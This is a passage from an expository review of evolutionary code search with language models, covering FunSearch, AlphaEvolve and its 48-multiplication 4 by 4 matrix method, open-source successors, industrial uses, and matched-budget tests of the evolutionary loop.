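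In a longer Polyglot run, Population-Centered Evolution solved all 60 tasks after producing four new agents. Group-Evolving Agents produced 26, in 13 rounds of two, to reach its best score of 91.7%. With the same models and tests, better analysis greatly reduced the number of trials needed. But Population-Centered Evolution still needed a varied population, because it learned by comparing agents that had succeeded with agents that had failed.

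An agent may also become less effective as the problem changes. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, Yu and Yang (2026) evolved the instructions that guide coding agents together with the code those agents wrote, which was part of a neural network for predicting physical systems. They then started the search again with the best-rated agent from the finished run and kept that agent fixed. One of these new runs did worse than both runs with the original agent, and the other fell between them. Yu and Yang think the agent had adapted to making late refinements and was no longer suited to an early search. There were only two runs of each kind, but their explanation resembles the reason population-based training can beat any fixed learning rate.

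### Limits that people set

Critics can object that these systems are open-ended only within limits that people have fixed. POET can't make a gap wider than 10 units or a stump higher than 5, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its robots can cross every possible course. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its language model, its benchmark or its rule for picking parents. A benchmark can also stop measuring improvement, as the perfect Polyglot score shows. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Organon* that a system can't fix the cause of a stall if it isn't allowed to change the part responsible.

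One response is to let the system change more of itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls two recent systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended" because they can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Ahmed and colleagues at Huawei built an agent that can rewrite how it picks parents, diagnoses problems and revises its own methods. On ten algorithm-design tasks, it scored 20.5% higher on average than EvoX, which can change only some parts of its search. But the evaluator and the number of trials stayed fixed, so people still decided what counted as an improvement.

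Another reply is to let the goals change as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the coding tasks along with the agents, and OMNI-EPIC can in principle create any task that can be expressed in code. The main limit would then be how well the language model picks interesting tasks.

Removing every limit may also be a mistake. Novelty search almost always solved the hard maze with its outer walls in place and almost never without them. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue that AlphaGo's search was manageable because the rules of Go restricted it. By their definition, a system also stops being open-ended for people once its products become too complex for them to learn from.

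The objection is strongest against claims of endless innovation, which no experiment of a few weeks could establish. A more modest claim is that a system stays open-ended for a certain time, as AdA did for about a month. Researchers can test this by running the system longer. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds, leaving open whether their agents would have kept improving.

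## How language models evolve code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model changes programs, and test scores determine which changes later rounds build on. This approach, called code evolution, grew out of genetic programming, which evolves programs through random edits. Genetic programming never scaled well to large programs, mainly because random edits usually break code. Language models make far better edits, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used them to improve on a 1969 method of multiplying matrices.

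### Random and informed edits

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes another obstacle to genetic programming. Researchers often have to choose in advance which functions and variables evolution may use, and this limits what it can produce. Human programmers can use any code they like, and they learn to make several changes that work together.

One approach to evolving code uses a language model to write the mutations. This "diff model" is trained on changes that programmers saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, each with a short message describing its purpose. Given a program and a message, the model predicts the change a programmer would make.

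The researchers compared the diff model with random mutation on a short program that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They inserted up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two) and counted how often a single mutation repaired everything. Random mutation succeeded much less often with each added bug, and none of 100,000 random mutations repaired all five. If a random edit has a 1-in-20 chance of fixing any one bug, for example, it has about a 1-in-3-million chance of fixing five at once. The diff model, with only 300 million weights, could repair all five. Its success rate held up as the number of misnamed variables grew, and fell only when the researchers added the incorrect divisor.

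The test is hard for random mutation because it requires fixing every bug in one step. Ordinary evolution could fix the bugs one at a time if each repair raised the score. But a program with three bugs left may score no better than one with five, in which case selection cannot favor the program with fewer bugs.

In the main experiment, the model evolved Python programs that construct simulated walking robots. Its instructions were as vague as "Small change to make_walker function". The search started from one mediocre hand-written design, used MAP-Elites to select which robots to keep, and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. The task was absent from the model's training data, but its general training in programming was enough to make its variations useful.

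### FunSearch

Google DeepMind then applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, whose best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n, and nobody knows the answer when n is greater than six.

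FunSearch evolves only the short function that assigns a priority to each point. A fixed program then builds the set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model receives two earlier versions of the function, in order of score, and writes a third.

The results took on the order of a million samples from the model. In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. At that rate, a researcher needs about a hundred runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Other problems were easier, and on some, every run beat the previous best.

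The researchers also made the search more efficient by reading an evolved function for a related problem. They noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically, so they searched only among symmetric solutions. This set was much smaller, which let them handle far larger cases. FunSearch had raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

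### Islands and migration

FunSearch keeps its programs varied by dividing them into groups, called islands, that evolve separately. In the traditional version of this method, a few candidates occasionally migrate between islands. Frequent migration spreads good ideas quickly, so islands spend less time stuck with poor candidates, but it also makes the islands more alike.

FunSearch uses a drastic form of migration. Every four hours, it deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs have the lowest scores, then restarts each of those islands with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. If four islands have best scores of 14, 12, 10 and 9, the last two lose all their programs, and each restarts with either the program that scored 14 or the one that scored 12.

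Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that get the same score on every test input. It picks group i, with overall score sᵢ, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups have scores of 10 and 12, the better group has a 62% chance of being chosen at T = 4 and an 88% chance at T = 1. FunSearch lowers T as an island gains programs and periodically resets it, so each island alternates between trying many kinds of program and concentrating on the best. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

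### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve extends this approach from one short function to entire files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies an evaluator and a complete starting program, which can be very crude. Special comments mark the blocks of code that the system may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. Each round has five steps:

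1. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs that serve as "inspirations".
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and a set of instructions. The user can add background material such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. Each edit quotes an exact piece of the existing code and gives the new code that should replace it.
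4. The system applies the edits to a copy of the parent and tests this child in stages of increasing difficulty.
5. If the child is promising, the system stores it in the database with its scores, so that later rounds can build on it.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate a round with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains the parent program, which has an accuracy of 86.2%, and an earlier program with 79.6%. The model's reply describes the network as having only three blocks of layers. It increases the number to six and switches from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, whose weight decay helps the larger network classify new images. A random edit would be very unlikely to combine two such complementary changes.

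Testing programs in stages can save a lot of computation. Suppose 1,000 programs take a one-minute test, the best 100 take a one-hour test, and the best 10 of those take a ten-hour test. The total is about 217 hours, whereas giving every program all three tests would take about 11,000. However, staged testing can discard a program that does badly on the short tests but would have done best on the longest one, just as population-based training can erase a run that starts slowly.

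The 2025 version used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and supplied many proposals, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied fewer but better ones. A model can also suggest changes to the prompt's instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

The program database draws on both MAP-Elites and islands. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features used to preserve variety, so the database can keep a short program even when a longer one scores higher.

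In AlphaEvolve, the language model writes the edits, while a search controller, a fixed procedure that people wrote, chooses which program to edit and which others the model reads. People also have to specify the problem well, which can take a long time even though it involves only a few files. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and forms of scoring that led it to valid solutions.

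### Why stronger models help

The model's knowledge matters much more in AlphaEvolve than it did in FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can be hours, on many processors |
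| Information in the prompt | Earlier solutions only | Earlier solutions, results and background |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |

FunSearch left little room for a more capable model to do better. Its model was given two short functions and wrote a third, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues regarded it mainly as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea. They found that the exact choice of model made little difference, provided it had been trained on enough code. AlphaEvolve can give its model information about the problem and let it make coordinated changes across a long program, so the model's understanding matters more than it did in FunSearch.

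In both systems, the model's edits draw on what it learned from human code. Neither the model nor its users can predict which edit will work, so the search still depends on selection. Simon's description of problem solving as trial and error combined with selectivity fits AlphaEvolve well, and the fall from millions of samples to thousands is what he would have expected from a more selective searcher. But the whole reduction can't be attributed to the stronger model, because AlphaEvolve also has better prompts, longer tests and more freedom to change the code, and it worked on different problems.

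### Multiplying 4 by 4 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven in 1969. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write out his method, which includes these two products:

ρ₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂),
ρ₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂.

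The sum of ρ₁ and ρ₂ is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, and this is the top-right entry of the answer. This saves nothing yet, since the usual method also needs two multiplications for that entry. But Strassen's method reuses ρ₁ for the bottom-right entry and ρ₂ for the top-left one.

A 4 by 4 matrix is also a 2 by 2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. The saving from reducing this to 48 compounds when a large matrix is repeatedly split into blocks. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, where 1,024 is 4⁵, the count falls from 49⁵ to 48⁵, or from about 282 million to 255 million.

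Any method of this kind is a list of products. Each product is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second, and a third set of weights determines how much of the product is added to each entry of the answer. For 4 by 4 matrices, each of a product's three sets has 16 weights, so a method with 48 multiplications has 48 × 3 × 16 = 2,304 weights. The weights must satisfy 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer.

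AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights, rather than evolving the weights directly. The starting program chose random values and used ordinary gradient descent to reduce the error in the equations. Gradient descent suits the weights and evolution suits the program's code, because the error varies smoothly with the weights but not with the code.

The evaluator ran each program from several random starting points and on several sizes of matrix. For each size, it recorded the smallest number of multiplications the program achieved and the share of starting points that achieved it. The share gave partial credit, so a program that reached 49 multiplications from 20% of starting points would score higher than one that reached 49 from 5%, even though neither had reached 48.

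Gradient descent normally ends with weights such as 0.4998, which solve the equations only approximately. The evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number to ensure that a method was exact. The prompt also included a plain-language request for programs whose solutions were close to such numbers.

The evolved program differed greatly from the original. It started from smaller random values, used AdamW instead of Adam, and added noise to widen the search. It also replaced some weights with random numbers during training, and a penalty gradually pushed the weights toward whole and half numbers. These changes took 15 mutations. Some were standard machine learning techniques, but the model still had to find a combination that worked on this problem.

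As with the 20-bit string, the search could collect these changes over many rounds instead of having to find them all in a single edit.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. An earlier AI method had reached 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Dumas and colleagues mention that someone else had already announced a similar result, so it is less clear than the headlines suggested that AlphaEvolve was first.

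### What others found next

AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers even when the matrices contained only real ones. Dumas and colleagues found that its 48 products form two families, of 16 and 32, and that symmetries turn any member of a family into the others. To remove the complex numbers from the whole method, they therefore needed only a change of coordinates that removed them from one product in each family and from four basic symmetries. The new version still uses 48 multiplications, all with rational weights, and it works in any number system that allows division by two.

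They also reduced the number of additions, which affect speed too. A version that first converts the matrices to different coordinates cut the total number of operations for large n by n matrices from about 10.8n^2.79 to 7n^2.79. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another version, with smaller rounding errors.

No one knows whether 47 multiplications are enough for ordinary numbers. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) gives 34 as the best proven lower bound and 48 as the best known method. In its experiments, gradient-based training failed to find a 48-multiplication method from any of 400 random starting points, although such methods exist. A similar failure with 47 would therefore be very weak evidence that no 47-multiplication method exists.

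The known solution may also be hard to improve in small steps. Some searches use "flips", which rearrange two products that share a factor without changing the final answer. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) examines a family of 48-multiplication methods that includes the rational one. A computer checked all 3,384 possible places for a shared factor and found none. A search that uses only flips between 48-multiplication methods therefore can't reach or leave these methods. Gradient descent can change all the weights at once, so this barrier doesn't apply to it.

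For very large matrices, mathematical reasoning has now achieved far more than any search over small cases. The exponent ω describes how the number of operations grows with the matrix size n. The usual method gives an exponent of 3, repeated use of Strassen's method gives about 2.807, and repeated use of the 48-multiplication method gives about 2.792. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved that ω is at most 2.25.

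Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, give a simpler version of the proof. It starts from the multiplication of polynomials. The product of two polynomials with a coefficients each has 2a − 1 coefficients, and 2a − 1 multiplications are enough to find them all. Doğan and colleagues measure how much matrix multiplication can be extracted from this operation. They prove that the amount is at least a^(4/3) and at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω), so

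a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω).

Both sides grow as powers of a, and the inequality has to hold however large a becomes. The exponent on the left therefore can't exceed the one on the right, so 4/3 ≤ 3/ω and ω ≤ 9/4.

In a November 2026 preprint, OpenAI went further and claimed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the preprint came with a machine-checked proof of only part of the argument. The proof of the upper bound covers all matrix sizes together and doesn't score a series of candidate methods. Its author may still have tried many arguments that failed, since a finished proof doesn't record them. Knowing the exponent also wouldn't determine the minimum number of multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices.

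### Changing the search itself

AlphaEvolve quickly inspired open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). OpenEvolve stays close to AlphaEvolve. Each of its islands keeps a MAP-Elites grid of programs, and copies of the better programs periodically migrate to neighbouring islands. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open, island-based system, which beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

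ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to waste fewer trials. Its novelty filter compares each new program's code with that of earlier programs before running any tests. If two programs look very similar, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful, and the system discards the new one if it isn't. This helps most when testing takes a lot of computation, because the check takes much less.

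ShinkaEvolve also learns which of several language models to use. It treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts, where a gambler has to balance playing the best machine so far against learning more about the others. A standard rule for this, UCB1, picks the model with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln N / nᵢ),

where N is the total number of trials and nᵢ is the number given to model i. Suppose one model has an average reward of 0.30 after 80 trials and another has 0.25 after 20. Their values are about 0.64 and 0.93, so the rule picks the second model, which has the lower average but has had far fewer chances.

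GEPA (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, evolves the prompts that tell a language model how to do a task. It has a model read the written record of an attempt, including any error messages, diagnose what went wrong, and revise the prompt. The record contains much more information than a score. For example, an error message might show that every answer used the wrong date format, which one new sentence in the prompt could fix.

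GEPA's selection rule also preserves specialists. These invented scores show why that matters:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 50 | 53 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 40 | 50 |

A search that kept only the prompt with the best average would keep B. GEPA can build on all three because each is the best at one task, and a later prompt may combine A's approach to the first task with C's approach to the second. This resembles MAP-Elites, with tasks in place of grid cells.

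EvoX also evolves the search strategy. In AlphaEvolve, people fix the rules for choosing parents and inspirations before the run starts, but the best rules may change as the search goes on. EvoX scores each strategy by how much the programs improve while it is in use. When progress slows, a language model writes a new strategy, which can change how the system selects earlier programs and what kind of edit it requests. The evaluator for the programs stays the same, so a new strategy succeeds only if it leads to programs with better scores.

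## What evolved code has achieved and where it is used

Code written by AlphaEvolve runs in Google's data centres and is used in training its Gemini models, and Google has offered the system to all its cloud customers since July 2026. Judged by current use alone, evolutionary search clearly persists in the form of code evolution. The results of code evolution range from mathematical records to faster encryption, though some of the gains are smaller than they appear.

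### Mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity. Starting from simple or random constructions, it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be optimal.

The improvements were mostly small. One problem is to find the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record was 592, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. It also reduced the number of multiplications for 13 matrix products besides the 4 by 4 case. For example, multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 6 matrix now takes 90 multiplications instead of 93.

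On many problems, as with the 4 by 4 matrices, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. Calling a language model is slower than testing one construction, but one call can produce a program that tests millions. The final result often came from a series of programs, in which early ones made large gains and later ones made fine adjustments.

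*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, reports AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems, including its failures. The system again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on several, although the four mathematicians think experts could have found some of the improvements with traditional methods. AlphaEvolve is built to find examples, which prove a bound in only one direction. An arrangement of 593 balls proves that at least 593 fit, but it doesn't rule out 594.

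AlphaEvolve did best when the score could rise gradually. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the cylinders that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so the mathematicians scored the distances between them instead, and the search became faster and more successful. AlphaEvolve was also good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when nobody had taken the time to look for it. The mathematicians consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

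Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite geometry such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set small. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When the mathematicians told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without suggesting a method, it quickly found such sets. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this increases the number of points left out from about 94,000 to about a million. In three dimensions, the mathematicians simplified one of AlphaEvolve's complicated constructions by hand and got a better one.

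They also compared language models on the same problem, which is the most relevant kind of evidence on whether better designers need less search. On a fairly easy problem about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, but it could still beat the published record for a few dollars. The gap in calls tended to widen on harder problems, and the cheap model never found the most elaborate Nikodym sets. But runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

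### Results for a few hundred dollars

Other groups have found new mathematical objects with the open-source OpenEvolve. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for tables of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but without ones in all nine places where any three rows cross any three columns. They found tables of 11 by 21, 11 by 22 and 12 by 22 with 116, 121 and 132 ones, respectively. Other mathematicians had already proved that no valid table of these sizes could have more, so the three maximums are now known exactly.

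The search also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, at no more than $30 each. These results are less impressive because Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier published lower bounds to beat. On seven sizes with known answers, the search found the right number for only four of them, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues at IBM evolved programs that generate codes for protecting quantum computers from errors. Such a code stores k logical qubits in n physical ones. Its distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the stored information undetected. The researchers rate codes by kd²/n. The leading code with 144 physical qubits has k = 12 and d = 12, so it scores 12 × 12²/144 = 12.

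For about $400 in language model use, the search tested around 200,000 codes and produced 465 distinct ones. The best with 144 qubits had a rating of 12, the same as the known code. Exact checking was essential because the search at first converged on a type of code that always has a distance of 2. For one of these codes, with 32 logical qubits, the usual quick estimate allowed a distance of up to 14 and therefore a rating of up to 43.6, while the true rating was 0.9.

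### Google's own systems

Data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of one resource while it still has plenty of another. For example, a machine with free memory but no free processor time can't accept another job. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks machines for each new job. If the job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

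−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule scores machines higher when the job would use both resources evenly. Suppose a job would take half the free processor capacity on either of two machines, but half the free memory on the first and an eighth on the second. The first machine scores −3 and the second −4.875. The second would have more memory left over, but too little processor capacity to use it.

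Google deployed the rule across all its data centres after testing it on recent workloads that the search had not used. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. They don't estimate the saving in money, but in a fleet of a million machines it would equal 7,000 machines for as long as the rule stays in place.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program written for a particular chip, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing their size. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, but this cut total training time by only 1%, or one day in a 100-day run. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the kernel's own running time, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time.

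AlphaEvolve has helped to train the Gemini models that write its edits. This is a weak form of self-improvement, because faster training does not in itself make the next model's edits better, and ten successive reductions of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%.

The first result in chip design was also modest. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in TPUs, Google's AI chips, but standard design software independently found the same saving at a later stage. By May 2026, according to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and Google had built one of its more surprising circuits into the next generation. They give no figures for that circuit, but they report that AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

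### Compilers, processors and encryption

The same review credits AlphaEvolve with shrinking software by nearly 9%. This result appears to come from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), a project on compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions. *Magellan* evolved the rule that determines when a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Copying often makes a program larger, but it can make it smaller when the function has only one caller.

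The search began with a rule that never copied anything. After a day and a half, the evolved rule made one of Google's search programs 5.23% smaller than it was with the hand-written rule in LLVM, a widely used compiler. The evolved rule had 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the hand-written rule, which has a broader job. Across more than ten other programs, the average reduction was 8.79%. A neural network that Google already used for this purpose achieved 8.52%, so the evolved rule improved on existing practice by about a quarter of a percentage point. It also has the advantage that engineers can read its code.

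Making programs faster was harder because the tests take longer and their results are noisy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at a rule that made the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same never-copy rule, still hadn't beaten LLVM after about a week. When Chen and colleagues started Gemini 3 Pro from the older model's best rule, it beat LLVM by 0.61%. This suggests that a stronger model can still depend on an older model's work, but the successful search also benefited from all the earlier trials.

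Processor designers have obtained similar gains. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a replacement policy determines what to discard when the cache is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve such policies. In two days it found one that made simulated processors 5.3% faster than the best earlier policy on traces of Google's workloads. On an older set of tests already heavily studied by researchers, a 0.9% gain took 18 days. Gupta and colleagues estimate that people had needed three to five times as long to develop the earlier policies.

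A second version, described in *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), designs prefetchers, which predict what data the processor will need next. A processor has prefetchers at up to three levels of cache, and an improvement at one level can cancel a gain at another. The original system made little progress on this problem, so the new version evolves one level at a time before adjusting all three together. Over two months and more than 12,000 candidates, it beat the winning human entry in a 2026 design championship by 0.3%. It led by two percentage points on single-core processors with limited memory bandwidth, but gained little on multi-core processors, whose simulations are much slower.

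The largest speed-up came in fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* reports that AlphaEvolve, using 100 TPUs, cut the time for an important operation from 10 milliseconds to 4 within 24 hours. The biggest gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats. Two operations in another encryption scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The encryption method stayed the same because the researchers had asked for better implementations, not new algorithms.

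### Commercial services

Google first offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and released it generally on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists 16 users. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its demand forecasts by more than 5% in 200 rounds. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4%, on top of earlier optimisation.

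These figures show that companies find the service useful, but Google chose the examples and names no customer for whom the service failed. The announcement also doesn't compare AlphaEvolve with an ordinary coding agent given the same time. A doubling of speed may be due as much to inefficient original code as to the search. InfoQ (2026) notes that the announcement gives no prices.

Former DeepMind researchers have also started a competitor to AlphaEvolve called Hiverge, based in Cambridge, England. The company raised $40 million in December 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*. Its investors include the chipmaker Nvidia. Two of its three founders led the work on FunSearch. Hiverge has helped Airbus plan which images its observation satellites should take and keep the satellites' movement to a minimum.

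### Exact tests and human preparation

All these projects had an evaluator that could score candidates automatically. Most also started from human-written code, often the best available.

| Use | Starting program | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | The rule already in use | Simulation of past workloads |
| Smaller programs | A rule that never copies functions | Size of the compiled program |
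| Cache replacement | The best human-designed policy | Speed of a simulated processor |
| Encryption | Expert-written code | Correctness tests, then running time on a TPU |
| Tables of zeros and ones | A program that makes a sparse table | Check for forbidden patterns, then number of ones |

The last evaluator is close to ideal because a computer can check all 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns in an 11 by 21 table almost instantly and without error. A full processor simulation, however, can take 12 hours, so testing 12,000 candidates one after another would take more than 16 years. The ArchAgent researchers used shorter simulations during the search and ran the long ones only on the finalists.

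People also limited the damage a bad candidate could do. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the compiler checks that copying a function is safe before it uses the evolved rule. A poor candidate could therefore waste resources but not produce a wrong answer. The encryption code had no such protection, so a programmer reviewed the best version before adding it to the library.

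Preparation time varied widely. Each of the 67 mathematical problems usually took a few hours at most to set up, while the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent months working out what to ask for. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ attributes most published successes to "very well designed environments" for the model and the search. Novikov and colleagues consider tasks outside AlphaEvolve's scope if progress depends on experiments that people must carry out by hand.

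## Matched-budget tests of the evolutionary loop

The successes of code evolution came from systems that combined it with strong language models, carefully prepared problems and many trials, so they don't show how much the evolutionary loop itself contributed. To find out, researchers have to give a simpler method the same budget, and few do. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that evolve their own settings or code for recommendation and ranking. None of the developers had tried random search with the same budget.

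All the methods in this table make many candidates and keep the best one at the end, but the simpler methods leave out different parts of the evolutionary loop.

| Method | Builds on its own earlier programs | Uses scores to choose which | Keeps a varied archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | No | No | No |
| Sequential sampling | Yes | No | No |
| Greedy search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full evolutionary system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

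If a full system beats independent sampling, at least one of the three features must help, but the system must beat greedy search to provide evidence that the archives and islands help.

### Evidence that the loop helps

Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve on two problems, matrix multiplication and the touching balls. In the "no evolution" version, the language model always received the same starting program, so it could never build on an improvement. The full system did significantly better with the same computing budget, averaged over three runs. Results also got worse when the researchers removed the background material from the prompts and, on matrix multiplication, when they used only a small model, so the loop was one of several things that mattered. They didn't try a version that kept inheritance but dropped the islands or the varied archive, so the results can't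 show whether those helped.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had ten runs, with a budget of 64 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 per run. Evolution used 16 for a first population and the other 48 for 12 rounds of four mutations. Its results kept improving throughout the budget, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs.

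Training might also let a model learn from its trials, which could make the archive unnecessary. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained small models with GRPO during the search, using each program's score as the reward. In one version, the model modified programs from an archive that could hold 10,000. In another, it always started from the initial program. The model trained without the archive did much worse than the one trained with it, and also worse than a model that had the archive but wasn't trained during the search.

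The researchers' explanation is that a model has almost no chance of writing an advanced program in one attempt, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. An archive lets the model accumulate improvements over many rounds.

Training did help when the model also had the archive. One test problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached an average sum of 2.35 after 200 training steps, each with 512 new programs. Without training, it reached 2.10, even with three times as many programs. With or without training, an 8-billion-weight model found a packing with a sum of 2.635983, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863.

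Archive size also mattered, but larger archives helped only in long searches. Up to about 20,000 programs, searches with an archive limited to 70 programs progressed faster because they returned to their best programs more often. After that, they improved very little, and searches with larger archives did better. Wang and colleagues used three runs per setting and one small model for this comparison.

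TTT-Discover, short for "test-time training", also trains the model while it searches. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve++*, explain that it reuses promising earlier programs and changes the training signal to favour rare breakthroughs. For a program with score Rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / (average of exp(βRⱼ) over the other programs in the group) − 1,

where β sets how strongly the best scores dominate. Suppose three programs score 0.90 and a fourth scores 0.95. GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of about +1.7. With β = 40, TTT-Discover gives it +6.4, because a single outstanding program is worth more to the search than a good average.

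These gains require a great deal of computation. Yan and colleagues note that both systems often generate 512 candidates per training step, so one step can use more computation than an entire run of an efficient evolutionary search. ThetaEvolve's comparisons match the number of programs or training steps, but not total computation.

### Twenty dollars per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) is the best-known challenge to elaborate evolutionary systems. It compares ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled, with $20 spent per method on each problem.

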